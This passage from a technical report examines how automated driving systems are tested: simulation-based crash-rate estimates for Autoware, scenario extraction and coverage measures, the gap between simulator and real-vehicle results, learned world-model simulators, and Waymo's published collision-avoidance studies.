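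The group checked the first result much more directly, by running 234 million plain simulations. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.3% of runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed, as did the crash types and impact speeds. This is good evidence that the mathematics works, although the plain simulations contained only about 37 crashes, too few to compare each type precisely. The group also found that a more common way of training the network made it underestimate the crash rate, so a faster method needs this kind of check.

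"Unbiased" here means only that the fast estimate has the same average as a slow one in the same simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, both estimates will be too low. The study also varied only the roads and moving vehicles, not the weather.

### A crash rate for Autoware in 2026

Several of the same researchers have since applied the approach to a complete assessment. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, through about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimated a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers in Michigan.

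The simulated human drivers crashed at almost exactly the real rate, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle and adjusted how often this happened until the crashes matched official statistics. Because the rate was adjusted to match, the agreement does not show that simulated drivers would make realistic mistakes around an automated vehicle.

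The estimate leaves out perception errors, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of all other vehicles. With real cameras and laser sensors, Autoware would probably have crashed more often. It is also a research platform, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

Autoware's poor result also makes it an easy case for the method. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. A system as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles to produce as many, and the choice of dangerous moments would matter much more. The program chooses them by estimating how a human driver would cope. If an automated system fails where a human would not, those crashes will be rare in the test and have large weights, like the single ordinary crash in the cut-in example.

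All these estimates should come with a margin of error. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report a failure rate without one, or without other evidence that the rate reflects real driving.

### Where the frequencies come from

The accuracy of the weights and exposures depends on the traffic data used to estimate them. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp describe how to extract scenarios from such data. Like Tenbrock and colleagues, they used drone recordings of German motorways, and they treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle once. A program tagged what the surrounding vehicles were doing, such as changing lanes or braking, and then searched for combinations of tags that make up a scenario. It found 2,992 cut-ins, 3,069 cut-outs and 20,351 cases in which the car ahead slowed down.

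Dividing these counts by the hours of driving gives the exposure. To get the parameters' distribution, testers measure each cut-in's speeds and distances and fit a curve that shows how common each combination is. The fit has to cover the parameters jointly. If 1% of cut-ins have a short gap and 1% have a large speed difference, treating the two as independent would imply that one cut-in in 10,000 has both. Drivers may avoid that combination, which would make it much rarer.

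The dangerous end of the curve is the least certain because it has the fewest data. If none of the 2,992 cut-ins had a gap below some value, then by the zero-event formula, such gaps could still make up as many as one in 1,000 cut-ins. A fitted curve gives a more exact figure there, but that figure comes from the shape of the curve, not from observation. De Gelder and Op den Camp's *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* also uses parameter statistics to decide which collisions are foreseeable, and the same uncertainty affects where that boundary lies.

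Testers also lose information when they reduce a recorded movement to a few numbers. To measure the effect, de Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 of the cut-ins, in which the other car was slower and close, and simulated each from ten starting distances. They ran every case twice, once with the recorded movement and once with a simplified version, and compared the two sets of results for four driver models.

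Simplified cut-ins with an instant lane change generally caused many false alarms, because the ego vehicle had less time to react. Adding the other car's acceleration as a parameter made the verdicts more accurate. Some simplifications missed failures, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. A simplified cut-out with constant speeds and an instant lane change missed nearly all the failures of the two most cautious model drivers. A simplified scenario with a car braking ahead, similar to the one in UN Regulation No. 157, also missed many failures.

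Adding parameters would reduce these errors but make the distribution harder to estimate from the same data and the parameter space harder to cover. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that manufacturers justify their choice of parameters for each system and pass criterion. They also suggest replaying some recorded scenarios unchanged to check that the simplified versions lead to the same verdicts.

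No single organisation has recorded enough driving to cover every region and season. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) therefore propose linking existing databases. The tester describes the operational design domain (ODD), and one search retrieves matching scenarios from all the databases, whatever their formats. The tester turns these into test scenarios, divides them among simulation, track and road, and uses the results to estimate the risk. SUNRISE, a European research project, built the common search layer, and its successor SYNERGIES is developing measures of how complete and representative the retrieved set is.

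Linked databases are useful for finding scenarios but less so for counting them. An accident database contains many cut-ins that ended in accidents but no record of the hours driven without one. Adding it to a database of everyday driving would make dangerous cut-ins look far too common. Exposure has to be estimated from continuous recordings, which Op den Camp and de Gelder specify for their risk estimate.

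### Four ways to measure coverage

Approval authorities also want to know how much of the ODD the tests have covered. The answer depends on what the tester counts.

| What the tester counts | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Tests included rain, darkness and roundabouts | Combinations, such as a roundabout in the rain at night, and what other road users do |
| Scenario categories | Tests included cut-ins, left turns and crossing pedestrians | Differences within a category, and categories that nobody listed |
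| Parameter space | Tests sampled gaps from 5 to 50 metres at regular intervals | Parameters that nobody varied, and failures between the tested values |
| Observed behaviour | The vehicle braked, changed lanes and waited during the tests | Behaviour that no test provoked |

The percentage of ODD attribute values that tests cover is easy to calculate, but it can easily make testing look more thorough than it is. With ten attributes of three values each, three well-chosen tests could cover all 30 values but only three of the 59,049 possible combinations.

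Testers can weight each scenario category by its share of crashes. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills, such as responding to a cut-in or merging into a roundabout, and Autoware passed six. The crash types involved make up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county. Like the American list of pre-crash scenarios, these figures come from human drivers, so they are unlikely to include one of Autoware's faults in the simulated town, where it sometimes stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

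Measuring coverage of a parameter space requires a rule for how much of the space each test covers. In Liu and colleagues' method, a passed test also covers nearby scenarios. The covered area is smaller for more dangerous scenarios, so these are tested more densely. They ran 36 cut-in scenarios three times each and set a 95% confidence level for concluding that the system has the skill being tested.

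That confidence depends on smoothness, the assumption that similar scenarios have similar outcomes. For the cut-ins, the researchers set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. Without this assumption, 36 random cut-ins without a crash would show only that the system crashes in less than about 8% of cut-ins.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead measures the volume of the region of parameter space in which the system gets into danger. This requires no traffic data, because it ignores how often each scenario occurs. But it also means that a dangerous combination of parameters counts the same whether it arises every day or never. If the result is a share of the total volume, it also depends on the chosen ranges. Doubling the range of gaps from 50 to 100 metres would roughly halve the dangerous share without any change to the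 vehicle.

Counting the behaviours observed in testing can reveal tests that never exercised the system. In 79% of the cut-in runs, Autoware reacted far more cautiously than necessary before the other car had moved into its lane. It passed all of these runs, but if it had already slowed down, the runs are little evidence of how well it brakes in an emergency. No complete list of possible behaviours exists, so this measure can't give a meaningful percentage. It works best as a check on the other three measures.

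### What completeness assumes

EU law requires "sufficient" coverage without defining it, and even a thorough set of tests supports a claim of completeness only under certain assumptions. Neurohr and colleagues list them for each step of the process. Besides smoothness, the most important are:

- **The categories are complete.** Either they include every relevant situation, or the testers can justify each omission. Experts can work systematically, but they can't guarantee this.
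- **The data contain what matters.** Every relevant influence must have left a trace in the recordings. If the recording format has no field for wet leaves on the road, no analysis will discover that they matter.
- **The data are representative.** The places, sensors and frequencies must fit the ODD. Cut-ins on German motorways may not resemble those in Naples.
- **The search reaches every dangerous region.** A program that optimises a measure of danger may find one such region thoroughly and miss another.

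These assumptions can fail together. If a city's recordings contain no trams, engineers may not create a tram category. Trams would then have zero exposure in the risk estimate, even though all the coverage figures could be close to 100%.

Testers may not need a complete list of scenarios, because whole-traffic simulation can create situations that nobody listed. In the simulated town, Autoware became stuck in a small roundabout when an entering car reached one particular position relative to it. Other cars entered without causing the problem, so a fixed set of roundabout tests would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. However, such a simulation can only recombine what its designers put in, so it won't produce an encounter with a tram or a fallen tree if they included neither.

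Testers can also put an upper limit on how often situations missing from their list occur. Suppose they record 10,000 hours of driving and can assign every event to a category on the list. By the zero-event formula, unlisted situations occur less than about three times in 10,000 hours, as long as the recordings are representative. At that rate, the system could cause a death in no more than one in 3,000 unlisted situations if it is to stay within the EU's suggested limit of one death in 10 million hours, even if it caused no other deaths. A manufacturer might argue that its vehicle slows down for anything it doesn't recognise, but it would need evidence from unfamiliar situations, including those found only on the road.

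An incomplete estimate is more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. Missing scenarios can only add crashes, so a total that is already too high is enough to fail the system, provided the included frequencies and the simulator are sound. Autoware's rate of 1,000 times the human figure would still disqualify it, whatever scenarios the researchers had left out. A total slightly below the human figure would be weak evidence for approval, because one missing scenario could raise it above that figure.

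## How well simulation results hold on real vehicles

A crash rate from simulation is only as accurate as the simulator. A system can pass in a simulator that is easier than reality and then fail on the road, while a simulator that is harder than reality produces failures that no real vehicle would have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. They want researchers to report the two errors separately, because the first can leave a dangerous fault undiscovered, while the second mostly wastes engineers' time.

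### Five sources of error

Suppose a car is driving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, when a child steps out 13 metres ahead. In the simulator, the car travels 3 metres before it brakes and another 8.3 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. It stops 1.7 metres short of the child, so it passes the test. The table shows three ways in which a real car with the same software could hit the child.

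| Source of error | What is different in reality | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | The road is damp, and the car brakes at only 4.5 metres per second squared | 11 km/h |
| Sensor rendering | The child's dark coat blends into the background, and the software recognises the child 0.3 seconds later | 14 km/h |
| Timing | The onboard computer is slower than the office workstation and adds 0.2 seconds | 7 km/h |

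A simulator can also reproduce one aspect of vehicle motion accurately and another badly. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares the same stunts in simulation and on a real vehicle. The peak angle between the direction the car pointed and the direction it moved was about 85 degrees in simulation and 87.6 degrees in reality. But the simulated peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and the simulated peak roll was only about a tenth of the real value. Ordinary driving is much gentler, but validating this simulator on the angle alone would still have missed the errors in acceleration and roll.

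The behaviour of other road users is a fourth source of error. In the AlpaSim challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) entered, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose the ego vehicle edges into a junction just as a recorded cyclist crosses in front of it. The replayed cyclist rides on, and the system passes the test. A real cyclist might brake in alarm and stop in the car's path, and the car would hit them if its software had planned for them to keep moving.

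The fifth source is chance. Software that misses the child only in some runs can pass a single simulated run by luck.

Simulators often give unstable results, though estimates of how often vary widely. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the simulator CARLA gave significantly different results when tests were repeated with identical starting conditions and events. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially unstable, with simulator bugs and the rendering engine among the causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of only 1% to 5%, depending on how a failed test is defined.

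The researchers who reported the last figure discarded the unstable tests from their data. This is reasonable when training a program to select tests, but a safety tester should keep them, because a scenario that sometimes ends in a crash is dangerous. Repeating the runs shows how often the crash happens, but it can't correct an error that every run shares. For example, if the simulated tyres grip too well, the stopping distance will be too short even when averaged over a thousand runs.

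### Apollo in simulation and on the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked how well simulation results held on a real car. They used Apollo 3.5, the version AV-Fuzzer also tested, and built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on.

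The simulated runs varied in when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Of the 1,294 runs, 26 (about 2%) were unsafe.

The researchers used plots of these results to choose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to the unsafe region, and two surrounded by other safe cases. They left out a second group of unsafe cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs, in which a pulley moved a dummy across the road.

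| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 8 track runs that the simulator had predicted would be unsafe, 5 were unsafe (62.5%), including one collision, and of the 15 it had predicted would be safe, 14 were safe (93.3%). If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulator was therefore a good guide to which cases were worth testing on a track.

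The percentages are much less certain. With so few runs, the true share of safe verdicts that hold could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%. The error was also large in the one case where a safe verdict did not hold. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Even 93% would be a poor result if it applied to all the simulated cases. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 cases that the simulator rated safe were actually unsafe, it would have missed about 85 dangerous cases, more than three times as many as it found. This estimate is probably too high, because two thirds of the track runs used cases chosen for being close to failure. The seven cases don't provide a better estimate, because they are not a random sample.

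Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment, which could not start the dummy automatically. Someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out, so the concrete scenario on the track differed slightly from the simulated one. To remove this difference, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from that run.

The real and simulated journeys still differed by between 5 and 11 at the worst point, on a scale that treats a metre and a second as equal. The five simulations of each run differed from one another by only about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

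The simulator was deterministic, so the variation among the repeats must have come from Apollo or from the connection between Apollo and the simulator. Replacing the simulator would not have removed it.

### Which errors matter most

The track runs could not show how much of the difference came from the sensors and how much from the car's motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in four ways:

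| Method | Vehicle motion | What the sensors detect |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real surroundings with virtual obstacles added |
| Real-world test | Real | Real |

In the second method, the small car drives across a real floor while its software receives images from the simulator. Cameras around the room track the car so the simulated view moves with it. If the results still differ from the real-world test, the simulated sensor data are the likely cause.

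Over hundreds of tests, differences in sensor data affected the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the real-world results, and pure simulation underestimated how much real runs vary. These results held for both a modular system and an end-to-end one. However, the tests used a toy-sized car and stationary obstacles. At motorway speed or on ice, vehicle motion could easily matter more.

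Few studies compare test verdicts from simulation with those from real vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Most compared sensor images, object detection or vehicle paths. Making an image more realistic does not necessarily change what the car does, but a delay of a fraction of a second can change the verdict if the car only just stops in time.

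Simulation results are hard to check on real vehicles, partly because of cost and danger. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that nobody can make the same drivers and pedestrians turn up at a real junction twice, and that staging the traffic there would endanger others. Researchers often use a more detailed simulator as the reference instead. *SimFusion*, for example, counts a failure as confirmed if it also occurs in a high-fidelity simulator.

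### Correcting a simulator with real drives

A simulator doesn't have to be exactly right if testers can measure how wrong it is. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, recorded real drives and simulated the same drives with the same driving software. In its simplest form, their method calculates

**real average ≈ average of many simulated drives + average difference (real − simulated) in the paired drives**

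For example, if the nearest other vehicle is 12 metres away on average in the simulated drives, and the real distance in the paired drives is on average 1 metre shorter than the simulated distance, the estimate is 11 metres. The full method also multiplies the simulated values by a weight that depends on how closely they follow the real ones.

At intersections, the group had 138 paired drives and another 781 that were only simulated. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without the simulator, the group would have needed 807 real drives to reach the same precision.

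The method keeps a poor simulator from distorting the estimate. When the group applied the method to a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, the simulations barely improved the estimate but did not distort it.

The method's main limitation for safety is that it estimates averages. A car can keep an average distance of 10 metres and still hit somebody once a year. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not covered such rare, severe outcomes. The simulator also reconstructed the same drives that supplied the real measurements, so the correlation could be lower in situations nobody has recorded.

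### Validating a simulator for one purpose

Because the accuracy of a simulator depends on what testers use it for, the EU rules do not approve simulators in general. In Part 4 of Annex III, the European Commission requires each manufacturer to show that its tools are credible for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its valet parking system stops for pedestrians at up to 10 km/h. It would have to:

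1. state the purpose, assumptions and limits of the tools, for example dry floors and indoor lighting, and list the scenarios it will use to validate them
2. check the code, estimate the numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most, such as the brakes' response time
3. compare the tools with physical measurements, such as how often the system detects a dummy and when it starts to brake
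4. show that the differences stay within limits it has justified for this purpose
5. estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin if necessary

For the third step, the manufacturer can validate the models of the vehicle, sensors and surroundings separately or together. Separate checks make it easier to find the cause of an error, but they can miss problems that arise only when the models interact, such as a camera model that is accurate but delivers its images too early.

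Suppose that in ten matched track tests, the simulated car stops on average 0.2 metres further from the dummy than the real one, with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the simulator will overstate the distance in the next test by less than about 0.5 metres, with 95% confidence. The manufacturer could then set a margin of half a metre and accept only simulated runs in which the car stops at least that far from the dummy. A run that ends 0.3 metres away would be unresolved and a good candidate for a track test.

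The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook" and must store every version of the tools that produced data for the approval. The authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests.

This procedure is sensible, but the European Commission sets no numerical limit on the error, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify one. The authority is also not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's competence with its own. The most demanding clause requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tools will perform "in the same manner" in scenarios that weren't validated. No finite number of comparisons can prove that, so the manufacturer also needs a physical or statistical argument. Ciuffo and colleagues devote about 30 pages of their guide to these assessments, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

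Manufacturers can reuse results from earlier assessments, but those results may not hold after an update to the simulator or the driving software. A new version of a simulator may be more accurate in rain and less accurate at night, and a new neural network may respond to details of the simulated images that the old one ignored.

A proposed amendment to the new UN rules, dated 10 June 2026, addresses the first of the five steps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain (a set of linked simulation programs). GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under informal review. Covering each toolchain separately would help assessors, because a company that tests braking in one and camera software in another could not use the validation of the first to support the second. Assessors would still need the physical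 comparisons, because documenting a toolchain's limitations does not measure its error.

### Simulators learned from driving data

In a conventional simulator, programmers model the roads, cars and light. Newer simulators learn some of this from recordings, in one of two ways. *Neural reconstruction* rebuilds a recorded drive so testers can view it from slightly different positions. A *world model* is a generative AI model that produces new sensor data as the drive unfolds.

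NVIDIA, the chip company, published a world model for driving in June 2026. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how it learned from about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. It works in a loop:

1. The driving software chooses an action.
2. A conventional program, AlpaSim, updates the position of the ego vehicle on a map that shows the other road users as boxes.
3. OmniDreams turns this map, the previous images and a text description such as "heavy snow at night" into the next camera images.
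4. The driving software receives the images and chooses its next action.

Unlike a reconstruction, OmniDreams can generate things that the original drive did not include, such as storms or a car with a mattress on its roof. With one camera, it produces 68 images per second on a single high-end processor, which is fast enough to test driving software in real time.

It is harder to establish that a world model's images are accurate. The model might draw a pedestrian in fog slightly more clearly than a real camera would, and the driving system would then pass a test it should fail. A distant cyclist might also disappear from one image to the next. The cyclist's box would still be on the map, but the driving software receives only the images.

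NVIDIA's researchers held back 5,000 recorded clips for evaluation, many of them showing rare conditions such as snow and accident scenes, and used 300 longer clips to check whether the generated video stays consistent over a minute. But a recording shows only what happened on the path the original car took. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that a match with recordings does not establish that a simulator is right once the driving system leaves that path. If the system swerves left where the human driver braked, there is no recording to compare with the generated images.

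*OmniDreams* also reports that a driving model built from the world model collided in 4.2% of tests, compared with 6.9% for a model about five times as large. This is evidence that the world model learned something useful about driving, but it doesn't show whether a crash in generated video would also happen on a road.

Another way to measure fidelity is to compare the decisions driving software makes on real and simulated data. This is more relevant to safety than comparing images. *RealEngine* (2025), which reconstructs both camera and laser sensor data, made this comparison with two driving systems and found a gap of about 1%. However, the test was open-loop, meaning the software's planned path did not affect its next sensor input, so small errors could not build up. An average score can also hide errors in opposite directions, such as one pedestrian recognised too early and another too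 late.

Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several kinds of sensor. The survey gives this as a reason to test whether the sensors agree with one another, whether road users react plausibly and whether the scene stays consistent over time. A pedestrian who appears in the generated laser data but not in the camera image would be an obvious fault, while one missing from both would be harder to notice.

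The paired drives of Luo and colleagues are the strongest published evidence here for using a learned simulator in a safety argument, because they compare the simulator with driving on real roads. But they cover only a reconstruction simulator, two kinds of road and average distances. None of this evidence shows that a pass or a crash in a world model's generated video predicts the result on a track. For now, developers can reasonably use world models to look for failures and then check those failures by other means. A claim that a system is safe because it passed in generated video would need many more matched tests like those Fremont and colleagues ran.

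### What a few matching track tests can support

How much agreement a tester needs depends on the claim.

| Use of the simulated runs | What a few matching track tests can support |
|---|---|
| Finding faults | A crash that also happens on the track is a real fault, even if the simulator is often wrong |
| Comparing two software versions | A clear difference, if the simulator's errors affect both versions equally |
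| Passing a defined scenario | A pass with a sufficient margin, within the tested speeds and conditions |
| Estimating the rate of rare crashes | Very little |

A company might randomly choose 20 scenarios that its car passed in simulation and repeat them on a track. If the car passes all 20, the company can be 95% confident that the car would fail fewer than about 14% of its simulated passes on the track. Out of a million simulated passes, the car could still fail up to about 140,000 on the track.

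Engineers can often validate a simulation model beyond the exact conditions they tested if they can assume that small changes in conditions cause only small changes in results. They can assume this for braking distances, but not for recognising objects. A few track tests on dry asphalt can therefore validate a brake model over a useful range of speeds, but a few tests can't validate a simulated camera for a whole city.

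Simulated crash probabilities are hardest to confirm on real vehicles when crashes are rare. If a simulator gives a crash probability of one in 100,000 cut-ins, but one in 10,000 of the cut-ins passed in simulation would end in a crash in reality, the true probability is about 11 times as high. To rule out an error that large with 95% confidence, a company would need about 30,000 randomly chosen track tests without a crash that the simulator missed. At 12 minutes each, these tests would take more than eight months of continuous driving. More simulated runs can't replace them, because every run uses the same inaccurate models of tyres, cameras or pedestrians.

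## How companies test: published results and interviews with engineers

For every new version of its software, a developer has to decide whether the tests justify letting the vehicle onto the road. Waymo described how it does this in a series of detailed papers, the most important from 2021 and 2022. The software Waymo tested is now several years old, so the papers are a better guide to its method than to today's robotaxis.

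### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running a driverless taxi service. They asked what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving one of the vehicles. They gave the road users in each crash one of two roles. The *initiator* did the first surprising thing, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the *responder* had to react. These terms don't imply legal fault.

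An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that the client was Waymo. These crashes had 166 initiators and responders. The researchers dropped 56, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians, because Waymo's software could not stand in for them, and another 19 because the map did not fit or the speed limit was above 72 km/h. That left 91 roles in 72 crashes to simulate.

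Swapping the driver takes some care. If the original driver was speeding, a car that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the crash by luck. The researchers therefore:

1. worked out the paths both vehicles would have followed if neither had reacted
2. found where those paths met
3. timed Waymo's car so that, driving normally, it would reach that point at the same moment as the other vehicle
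4. started it so far back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let the software drive

The other vehicle never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Role of Waymo's car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

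The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of the software's safety. The original drivers had run red lights, misjudged gaps or drifted off the road, so software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane avoids those crashes without any emergency action. A sober, attentive person would have avoided most of them too. The study also used only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include a crash that only software would cause.

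In all three unchanged responder crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, and in the four milder ones, a vehicle turned left in front of it. In the best of those four, the software cut the impact speed from 63 to 21 km/h and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, it cut the speed only from 69 to 56 km/h and the risk from 48% to 37%. The software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving because it had slowed down or adjusted its path early.

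Scanlon and colleagues warn that these results are not a full estimate of the safety benefit, and that judging a system by so few crashes risks tuning it to those crashes.

### A model driver who never looks away

Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk or distracted, so beating them proves little. In a follow-up from 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". No real person drives like this all the time. The model works in three steps:

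1. *Response time.* An analyst marks when the surprising behaviour starts and when the stimulus ends. The time between them is the ramp-up time. The response time is a constant plus a multiple of the ramp-up time, fitted to recordings of drivers who were watching the road.
2. *Braking.* The deceleration rises to 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds.
3. *Steering.* The simulation tries braking alone, braking with a swerve to the left and braking with a swerve to the right, and keeps the best result. A human driver would have to choose.

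If the model's response time is 0.5 seconds plus 0.8 times the time a hazard takes to appear (both numbers are invented), it responds after 0.66 seconds to a pedestrian who appears within 0.2 seconds, and after 1.7 seconds to a car that creeps out over 1.5 seconds. The threshold model in UN Regulation No. 157 uses the same delay in both cases and doesn't include steering.

In 16 of the responder cases, Waymo's car had to brake or swerve hard. It avoided 12 of these crashes, and the model driver avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model driver reduced it by 84%.

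A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. If the two drivers were equally good, both of those cases would favor Waymo one time in four. The injury estimates are more convincing, because Waymo's car had the lower risk in all six cases in which either driver crashed. That would happen by chance about one time in 64 if the cases were independent. But all six involved a vehicle turning left, so the advantage may come from a single skill, reacting early to such turns.

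A larger limitation is that the model starts the emergency at the speed and position of Waymo's car. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, and the model driver responds after 0.8 seconds. It needs about 12 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 25 metres from 50 km/h. If the robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h, the model starts at that speed and also hits the child. The robotaxi then does no worse than the model, although a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

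This choice isolates emergency reactions, as the researchers intended. It also leaves out the skill that prevented most of the Chandler crashes.

### 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix

Waymo uses the same model driver in its own release tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tested its software before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In these tests, Waymo's car always responds to a conflict that another road user starts, and all its equipment works.

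The engineers started with the scenarios from Chandler and removed those that did not apply, such as roundabouts. They then looked for what was different about a dense city. Waymo's vehicles met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider who suddenly leaves a crossing, and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

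Most scenarios began as recordings on a test track. The crew staged each encounter at a safe distance, and engineers could then make it dangerous in simulation by changing the other vehicle's timing or speed. When a scenario was too risky or impractical to stage, engineers built it entirely in software.

A scenario that every driver passes, or that nobody could pass, doesn't help tell good drivers from bad ones. The engineers therefore varied the model driver's response time and checked whether its failure rate changed significantly in each group of scenarios. If it did not, they added more scenarios. This makes the test sensitive to differences in reaction time, but it favours situations that are hard for people. Kusano and colleagues rely on other methods, such as hazard analysis, to find failures in situations that are easy for people.

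The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model driver in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It also had to do so for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. Waymo gave the model a faster response time in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which made those groups harder to pass.

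The software met all the criteria. However, Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions for either driver, so readers can't tell how many crashes the software avoided, how much injury risk it removed or whether it passed by a wide margin.

The margin matters because the simulator's results vary between runs. When Waymo ran the whole test about ten times with the same software, the number of collisions in a group usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370. A group that passed by two collisions could therefore fail on the next run.

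To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track before each launch. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, so any errors should overstate the number of collisions. But the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and they provide little evidence about the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

The collision count also excludes impacts to the rear of Waymo's car, and the test does not estimate whether hard braking would cause a crash behind it. Because a system could brake too readily without scoring worse, the EU's test with harmless objects is a useful addition.

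The paper reports that engineers reviewed 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these cases, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. Few developers have published such a direct measure of the gaps in a large scenario set.

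### Running tests made for ordinary cars

Waymo also tried its system on nine track tests that Euro NCAP and the American road safety agency designed for driver assistance. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that the car never touched a target, but that several tests did not work as planned.

In one test, a child dummy was supposed to appear suddenly from behind parked cars. The robotaxi's sensors detected the dummy before it was hidden, and the car slowed early. The crew had to add more parked cars and block the gaps beneath them. They also covered road signs and deleted a side road and a stop sign from the car's digital map, because the car kept slowing for the junction. In a cut-in test, they reduced the distance from 7.5 metres to 3 metres to provoke an emergency reaction.

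Schnelle and colleagues conclude that such tests can't be applied unchanged to a Level 4 system. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, since the recommended alternative is Waymo's own kind of simulation-based testing. But the problem with hidden pedestrians is real, and approval authorities could face it too. If testers fix the approach speed, the car can't show the caution they want to see. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could tamper with the results by preparing a special map of the test track.

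### What engineers say about their work

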